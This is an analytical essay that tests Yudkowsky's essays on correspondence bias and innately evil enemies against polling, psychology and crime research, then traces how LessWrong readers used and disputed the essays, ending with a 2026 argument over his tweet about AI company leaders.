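Polls that use the word "evil" get very different results. The SNF Agora Institute at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2024 that nearly half of American voters thought members of the other party "downright evil". A few years earlier, the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement containing the same phrase, and about 42% did. But when Axios and SurveyMonkey let people choose any words from a list that fitted the other party, fewer than a quarter of each side chose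 "evil", according to The Week's *Most Democrats think Republicans are bigoted. Most Republicans think Democrats are spiteful*. Agreeing with a ready-made statement is an easy way to express dislike, and people have less need to choose "evil" when they can choose "ignorant" or "spiteful" instead.

Answers also change when a survey asks people to compare their opponents with the average American. In an older Pew poll, 55% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats called the other side more immoral than the average American, and fewer than 40% of either party called it more unintelligent. Hartman and colleagues found the reverse, and they suspect the comparison explains the difference, because about half of "average Americans" are opponents too. One can also think a group slightly worse than average without thinking it wicked.

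Two polls from 2025 measured related attitudes. CBS News (2025) surveyed 2,489 adults that autumn and found that 49% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans thought of the other side as "enemies" rather than "political opposition". It defined enemies as people whose victory might threaten your life or your way of life. That is a judgment about danger, which a voter could make about a party he considers sincere. Pew Research Center's *A Year Ahead of the Midterms, Americans' Dim Views of Both Parties* measured views about manners as much as belief. In its September survey, 43% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats said their party should be at least somewhat accepting of officials who call the other party's officials evil.

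The newest figures suggest that these judgments depend partly on which party holds power. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), the United States was the only one of 25 countries where more people rated their fellow citizens' morality as bad (53%) than as good (47%). Democrats, who were out of power, were more likely than Republicans to give a bad rating (60% against 46%). Pew also found that in more than half of the countries, people who did not support the governing party were especially likely to think their compatriots immoral. If an election can change how immoral people think their compatriots are, those judgments can't be mainly about innate character.

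The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. People attribute worse motives to their opponents than those opponents attribute to themselves, and a large minority will call their opponents evil if a pollster offers the word. Most of the evidence comes from American party politics, where opponents are usually neighbours or relatives. People may well think worse of terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers.

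### How people explain the harm they do

The second claim, that wrongdoers mostly think themselves right, has some direct support. In *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Interpersonal Conflict* (1990), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and two colleagues asked 63 people to write about a time when somebody had made them angry and a time when they had made somebody else angry. As victims, they described the other person's behaviour as senseless or cruel and the harm as lasting, but as perpetrators they gave reasons and mitigating circumstances and treated the matter as closed. Everybody wrote both stories, so the difference can't have come from perpetrators being a different kind of person.

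These were everyday quarrels, and people chose which ones to write about. In a later experiment, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) gave everyone the same story and asked them to retell it as the victim or the perpetrator. Both groups distorted it to a similar degree. A perpetrator's belief that he was in the right, or a victim's belief that the act was senseless, is therefore evidence of how that person sees the event but poor evidence of what happened.

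The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai extend the claim to serious violence in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). Drawing on history and ethnography, they argue that most people who hurt or kill feel that they ought to. For example, a father who kills his daughter for the family's honour may hate doing it but believe that any decent man would do the same. They argue that people use violence to create, protect or repair relationships according to their idea of what those relationships should be.

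Fiske and Rai's theory supports Yudkowsky's view of how violent people see themselves, but not his explanation of their violence, which relies on their beliefs about their situation. The father may have no false beliefs about his situation. He knows what his daughter did and what her death will mean, but he disagrees with his critics about what honour requires. The theory also depends on how Fiske and Rai interpret cases they collected, so it doesn't show what share of violence is moral in this sense. A man who beats his wife and says she deserved it may be reporting his motive or making an excuse.

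### Terrorists and the September 11 hijackers

Mental illness explains little of terrorism. In *Mental Disorder, Psychological Problems and Terrorist Behaviour*, Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022) pooled the available studies and estimated that about 17% of terrorists had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives. The range of uncertainty is wide (11% to 26%), but they found no good evidence that the rate is higher than in the general population. Corner and Gill (2015), however, found signs of mental illness in about 32% of terrorists who acted alone and 3% of those who belonged to groups. This may be because groups can turn away recruits who seem unstable.

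However, a person without a mental illness can still be unusually callous, and researchers have rarely been able to properly assess terrorists' personalities. This evidence is therefore better at ruling out mental illness than a cruel disposition.

From what is known, the September 11 hijackers seem to have been ordinary men with an unusually strong commitment. The *9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes two rather different groups. Three of the four pilots had been students in Hamburg. Mohamed Atta had studied town planning there and was already rigid and severe in his religion. Ziad Jarrah came from a comfortable Lebanese family, had gone to Christian schools, and kept seeing his girlfriend in Germany until shortly before the attacks. Most of the men who were to overpower the passengers were unmarried Saudis in their twenties, without jobs or higher education.

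Chance also played a part. The Hamburg students had wanted to fight in Chechnya, but went to Afghanistan instead after a man they met on a train put them in touch with an al-Qaeda contact. Jarrah seems to have considered dropping out in the summer of 2001. In a farewell letter, he told his girlfriend that he had done what he had to do and that she should be proud of him, which is a clear example of a man seeing himself as the hero of his own story.

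The report's description of Atta suggests that temperament partly set these men apart from others in similar circumstances, or at least influenced who became the leader.

Al-Qaeda's public statements are relevant to Yudkowsky's assertion that the hijackers did not hate freedom. In 1998 Osama bin Laden and his allies justified killing Americans by citing American troops in Arabia, the sanctions on Iraq and support for Israel. In a 2004 video, bin Laden mocked President Bush's claim that al-Qaeda hated freedom, and asked why, in that case, it had not attacked Sweden. The contrast with Sweden suggests that American foreign policy had much to do with the choice of target.

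But a letter to the American people published under bin Laden's name in 2002 also attacks the United States for separating religion from the state, for making its own laws instead of following God's, and for permitting homosexuality, alcohol and lending at interest. The letter rejects these liberal freedoms on principle, much as Sayyid Qutb had. The commenters who said that jihadists oppose freedom as Americans understand it were right about the ideology, but the ideology alone doesn't explain the attack. Both statements were also propaganda for a Western audience, and neither shows what motivated a particular hijacker.

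### Repeated violent crime

Convictions for ordinary violent crime, by contrast, are concentrated in a small group. Falk and colleagues (2014), in *The 1% of the Population Accountable for 63% of All Violent Crime Convictions*, used national registers for 1973 to 2004 to follow nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden or living there. About 3.9% had at least one conviction for a violent crime. The 1% with three or more accounted for 63% of all convictions.

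This is the vending machine calculation with real data, and the result counts against the essay. These persistent offenders were 1% of the Swedes in the study but accounted for 63% of the violent convictions. Anyone who assumed that the person behind a given conviction was an average person having an awful day would usually be wrong.

Some of that concentration arises because Falk and colleagues defined persistent offenders by their number of convictions. Repeated convictions also don't prove a violent disposition, since a man can spend thirty years in bad circumstances, and the police may watch someone more closely after a first conviction. But persistent offenders were also more likely than other violent offenders to have a personality disorder, to misuse drugs and to have had their first violent conviction before age 19. That looks more like a lasting difference between people than a run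 of bad luck.

Rhee and Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour, including aggression, and attributed about 41% of the variation between people to genetic differences. The figure describes a population and doesn't mean that 41% of any one man's violence is inborn. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that inherited differences in character matter little. These differences seem to come from many genes with small effects, so they produce a range of tempers rather than a separate breed of mutants.

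Psychopathy, the exception Yudkowsky allows for, is more common in prison than outside, but most prisoners are not psychopaths. In England and Wales, Coid and colleagues (2009) found that 7.7% of male prisoners and 1.9% of female prisoners reached the usual threshold on the standard checklist, which assesses traits such as callousness and lack of remorse. The checklist also counts past criminal behaviour, which raises prisoners' scores. North American studies tend to report higher rates, often between 15% and 25% of male prisoners. Even there, most men in prison for violence are not psychopaths, although many may be more aggressive or impulsive than the average nonviolent man.

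## How LessWrong used and disputed the posts

LessWrong readers have mostly cared more about how to treat people they disagree with than about how common violent dispositions are. Much of their writing on how to treat opponents resembles the two essays, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the advice to think well of opponents is far older than the forum. Links to the essays and readers' statements that the essays changed them are better evidence.

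### Links, reruns and reading groups

By July 2025, nearly 60 posts and comments, almost all on LessWrong, linked to *Correspondence Bias*. The earliest is from September 2007. Judging by their titles, a few posts, such as "On Enjoying Disagreeable Company" (2010) and "Don't Apply the Principle of Charity to Yourself" (2011), were about how to behave. The principle of charity means interpreting what someone says in its most reasonable sense.

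LessWrong's wiki entry, also called *Correspondence Bias*, lists both essays and retells the vending machine story. It adds that people see the other person as "an evil mutant" and themselves as righteous. But in Yudkowsky's version, the onlooker thinks only that the kicker is angry and that his own kick was normal. The wiki's editors have applied the second essay's language to the first essay's story, which makes an everyday misjudgement sound like hatred.

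The group rereading of June 2011 changed the first essay's argument in a different way. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Correspondence Bias* describes the mistake as drawing conclusions about someone's general behaviour from a single episode, which is closer to the first commenter's view than to Yudkowsky's. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* kept the second essay's difficult point that killing the enemy may be the best option available. Commenters soon began discussing what someone should do if he discovers that he is the evil mutant.

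A reading group worked through *Politics and Rationality* in July 2015. More recently, people have met weekly to discuss the Sequences at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #9 (Tuesday 11/05)* (2024) assigned readings about politics for the night of the American presidential election. The group met in an attic and banned talk of the election there, while more than 150 people were expected at a watch party in the same venue. One participant argued that most people see themselves as neither villains nor heroes, and the discussion of "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?" led to a poll of over 2,000 people. "Correspondence Bias" came up again in July 2025, at *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group 42*.

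Some readers say "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?" changed how they argue. One had tried ever since to be as charitable as possible to opponents, but found it hard. When angry, this reader found it helped to look at the other person and silently repeat a wish for them to prosper. Another reader wanted to extend the lesson from "evil" to "stupid", because dismissing a fool gives the same rush of righteousness as denouncing a villain. The extended lesson would fit the survey evidence better, since Americans rate their political opponents as more unintelligent than immoral.

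These reports come from people who liked the essay enough to comment on it, and nobody checked whether they argued differently afterwards. At least one of them had held the same view for years before reading it.

### From a probability to a rule of conduct

In *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, Yudkowsky offers his advice "not as a moral point, but as a strict question of prior probability". The reader who resolved to be charitable therefore drew a conclusion that isn't in the essay. Yudkowsky never tells anyone to trust an opponent, and he allows for shooting one. To derive a rule of conduct from his claim about probability, one also has to know how much harm each kind of mistake does.

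Duncan Sabien, who writes on LessWrong, discusses those costs in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a list of guidelines for people who want to think and argue clearly. The fifth guideline tells them to aim for the truth and "behave as if your interlocutors are also aiming for convergence on truth". Sabien acknowledges that even on LessWrong, many people put other goals first much of the time. But he thinks misunderstandings and small lapses of temper are far more common than bad faith, and that anyone who responds to apparent hostility with hostility will often escalate a quarrel and look like the one who started it. He recommends giving people a chance or two more than one normally would, because those acting in bad faith will usually prove it soon enough.

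Sabien's claim about misunderstandings has the same form as Yudkowsky's remark that late buses are more common than furious mutants, and the same weakness, since it rests on his own impression of the numbers. He makes a similar estimate about strawmanning, which means misrepresenting a position to make it easier to attack. He finds it hard to believe that even one in five of the cases people complain about involves deliberate deception.

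How much patience this justifies depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a false accusation does four times as much harm as giving another chance to someone who is acting in bad faith. Then the accusation is worth making only if the chance of bad faith is above 80%. If the extra chance does four times as much harm as the false accusation, as it might when the other person is negotiating a ceasefire he means to break, the threshold falls to 20%. So two people can agree about how rare bad faith is and still reasonably disagree about how to treat someone they suspect of it.

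Sabien's tenth guideline is to hold yourself to "the absolute highest standard" when assessing what others feel, value and think. This is close to Yudkowsky's demand for an accurate picture of the enemy, and it would rule out flattering guesses as well as hostile ones.

Sabien says he made his list by naming thirteen people who argue unusually well, then writing down what they do that others don't. Yudkowsky is one of the thirteen, so Sabien acknowledges the influence of Yudkowsky's example, but not of these two essays. The list is also not among the pages that link to "Correspondence Bias".

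Another of the thirteen soon wrote his own list of norms. In its entry on goodwill, he recommends rewarding people who reason well, and preferring forgiveness to punishment and civility to rudeness. This list isn't among the linking pages either. He quotes Yudkowsky's lines about treating arguments as soldiers, but in the wording of the essay that opens the book's part on politics, which differs slightly from that in "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?".

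A commenter objected that people who follow such norms would lose a public debate to a dishonest opponent, as scientists have lost to creationists who had worse evidence but better rhetoric. The list's author conceded that goodwill would not be among his top ten tips for dealing with bad actors. He had written the list for a community whose members mostly want to find out what is true. A rule that works among people who share a goal may work badly against outsiders, such as the hijackers in "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?"

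### Bad faith without bad people

In 2017, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued that being able to expect good intentions is an extremely valuable public good. He wrote that in small communities with a lot of trust, almost everyone is almost always trying to do good by their own lights. This limits Yudkowsky's principle that everyone is the hero of their own story to a setting where it is more likely to be true. Soares added that casting doubt on people's intentions does damage even when the doubt is justified.

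Benjamin Hoffman replied in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) that this leaves out most of what goes wrong. A company might test different versions of an advertisement, keep whichever attracts the most customers, and never ask why it works. Nobody there decides to lie, but nothing in the process favours true statements over false ones, so the company will end up making false ones. Hoffman thinks organisations that depend on public support can drift into dishonesty in the same way. An outsider can see the pattern in what they publish without knowing their private thoughts.

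Hoffman uses "disposition" to mean such a pattern, not an inborn trait, and he thinks incentives produce it. He agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody is intrinsically a bad person, and gives a version of the argument about mutants: bad faith would not be so common if it took an exceptionally bad character. They differ over the burden of proof, which Yudkowsky puts on whoever proposes an unusual disposition and Hoffman puts on whoever claims that someone is trying to inform others honestly. Hoffman reasons that honesty constrains what people say, and that one should not assume any given constraint is in force. Both can be right if departures from honesty are common and wicked characters are rare.

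Hoffman is less convincing when he argues from evolution. He asks why people would be so quick to suspect bad intent if it were rare. One answer is that missing a real enemy can do far more harm than suspecting a friend, so quick suspicion could be useful even if it were usually wrong. A commenter offered another answer, that speaking ill of rivals is a common strategy and an accusation of bad faith needs little evidence to be damaging. The commenter also asked whether Hoffman had met the standard of evidence he wanted from others, and Hoffman admitted he had not.

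Hoffman had been criticising organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Several readers thought he had undermined his case by comparing one of these organisations to a confidence game, which made it harder to see him as a fair judge. Another defended harsh criticism, arguing that organisations with strong incentives rarely change until bad publicity gives them a strong reason to. Hoffman said that he had tried to discuss actions rather than people. He feared that people would replace the individuals who had said misleading things and leave the incentives unchanged, a mistake that follows from blaming dispositions for what situations cause.

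Zack Davis goes further in *Assume Bad Faith* (2023). He defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, whether or not one means harm. By this definition, a uniformed soldier who shoots at you is acting in good faith unless he waves a white flag first. Davis thinks hidden motives are everywhere, and that people are often unaware of their own because they lie most persuasively when they believe the lie. He counts acting on these unconscious motives as bad faith too. If someone tells you that a green apple is red, you end up with a false belief whether they were lying or wearing tinted glasses.

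Davis's evidence is how ordinary disagreements end. If you think a concert is on Thursday and a friend has just read on the website that it is on Friday, you change your mind at once. People rarely do this in politics, so Davis infers that something other than a wish to be right motivates them. In his example, a factory owner and an environmentalist argue before a regulator about whether a gas makes birds unhappy. Their real disagreement is about whether the owner may build on a wetland, but the regulator has power to protect only birds.

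Davis is right that arguments like this are common, but persistent disagreement doesn't prove a hidden motive. Under Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, two ideally rational people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. But as one commenter noted, people often start from different priors. A devout man and an atheist can both sincerely want the truth, hear the same testimony about a miracle and still disagree strongly.

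Still, if Davis is even partly right, he undermines Yudkowsky's claim that looking for discreditable motives will leave you "flat wrong" about the enemy's mind. People can sincerely believe a story about themselves that hides the motive for their behaviour. Davis's conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He advises most people to answer the argument and leave out motives. He says anyone who does raise motives should name a specific one, which the other person can rebut, instead of making a general charge of bad faith.

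In the comments, a reader argued that Davis had missed the purpose of "assume good faith." The reader said that people in a quarrel tend to trust each other less and less and to magnify each other's mistakes. They can resist this by remembering that they may have misread the other person, which doesn't require believing anything false. Another commenter complained that Davis never worked out what people mean when they accuse someone of bad faith, which may differ from what he means.

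### Enemies who are not evil

In "Conflict vs. Mistake" (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described two ways of seeing politics. Mistake theorists see it as like medicine, with everyone arguing over the right cure for a sick patient. Conflict theorists see it as a war between groups who want different things, where debate matters less than power. Alexander leaned towards the first view, but thought he had been wrong to overlook how many people hold the second.

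Yudkowsky's second essay has elements of both. He explains the hijackers' actions by their beliefs, as a mistake theorist would, and then says one may have to kill them anyway.

Another LessWrong writer used Greenpeace as an example to argue for conflict, addressing readers who favour nuclear power and market solutions to climate change. He called Greenpeace their enemy, meaning that the two sides have lasting and opposed interests and should expect to work against each other, not that Greenpeace was evil. He thought most of its supporters were perfectly nice. In his view, nice people notice this, conclude that Greenpeace can't be an enemy, and lose to an organisation that is willing to treat them as one. As evidence he cited a 2019 letter to the US Congress in which Greenpeace USA and over 600 other groups promised to oppose laws that promoted nuclear power, carbon capture or emissions trading.

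The definition is consistent with everything Yudkowsky says about innate evil. The commenters mainly attacked the evidence. One pointed out that the letter was mostly about fossil fuels, and that a group may sign a joint letter without fully agreeing with it. Opposing nuclear power also doesn't show that Greenpeace does more harm than good for the climate. Another reader found a reasonable argument against some market schemes in five minutes: a rich country could pay the dictator of a poor country to ruin its environment. Several disliked the word "enemy", which suggests a wish to do harm, and one preferred "opponent".

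The writer replied that demanding extra rigour only for criticism leaves a community with too favourable a view of other people. That would be a bias, the opposite of the one Yudkowsky warned about. But the writer's critic wanted sources, and said he would not have downvoted the essay if it had been twice as harsh but properly supported.

### The dispute over AI companies

The Greenpeace writer also thought the same reluctance had led people on LessWrong to support DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that were racing to build an AI many of those people feared. His critic disputed this and linked to an old thread about OpenAI. The writer pointed out that the most popular answer in that thread advised people who cared about safety to consider working at OpenAI. The critic replied that whether someone should work at a company has little to do with whether the company does more harm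 than good.

By 2026, Yudkowsky also faced this complaint himself. He expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it. In late February, he tweeted to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) uses this tweet as its public example of a dangerous habit. It argues that if people keep hearing that two groups want to destroy each other, each group will put less effort into finding an arrangement that suits both, which makes conflict more likely, and that with AI involved, the conflict could end in catastrophe.

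The post's author doubted that the company leaders would behave as Yudkowsky said, but thought the tweet could do harm even if it were true. The amount of harm depends on what Hegseth and his colleagues already believed. One commenter thought that, in a department of war, a single tweet added little to the impression that people achieve their aims by destroying each other.

Other commenters defended the tweet as a warning, arguing that hostility can be one-sided and that a group is worse off if it doesn't know it has an enemy. The author accepted this in general but not in this case, because Yudkowsky had also attacked Hegseth, calling his position even worse than that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and so seemed to be setting the two camps against each other. The commenter then reread the tweet and concluded that Yudkowsky was addressing political leaders as a group, which would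 make it a warning.

One commenter also objected on grounds of honesty. Some plans for governing AI assume that the heads of rival companies will cooperate about as well as other business leaders do. The commenter thought this was plainly false of Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that keeping quiet about their hostility would leave policymakers relying on a false assumption.

Commenters came closest to the 2007 essays when they discussed the people who build AI. One said that anyone who insisted on building something likely to destroy humanity was an enemy. When challenged about calling people evil, he answered that it didn't matter whether they were evil, only that someone stopped them. Yudkowsky had reasoned the same way about an army crossing a border. Another commenter distinguished saying that people are doing a bad thing from saying that they are the kind of people who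 do bad things. A researcher who hears the second may start to behave like that kind of person, and others may give up trying to persuade him. These are practical reasons to avoid blaming dispositions, even when the blame is accurate.

The tweet doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that enemies are not innately evil. It predicts what company leaders would do if they no longer needed politicians, and many ordinary people in that position might drop an ally. Yudkowsky had also never denied that enemies exist. In *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking*, also from 2007, he wrote that "the truth does have enemies".

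The tweet fits less well with his advice on method. He had told readers to ask how the enemy sees his own situation, and had warned that the answer would not make the enemy look bad. Few company leaders can see themselves as people who throw their partners away like toilet paper. He had followed his advice more closely in a March 2023 essay for *Time*, where he wrote that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but carry on because they believe others would do so if they quit. The tweet attributes contempt to the researchers' employers without a similar account of what the employers believe. To support the claim, one would need to know how these leaders have treated allies they no longer needed, and whether other people with as much power have treated theirs any better.
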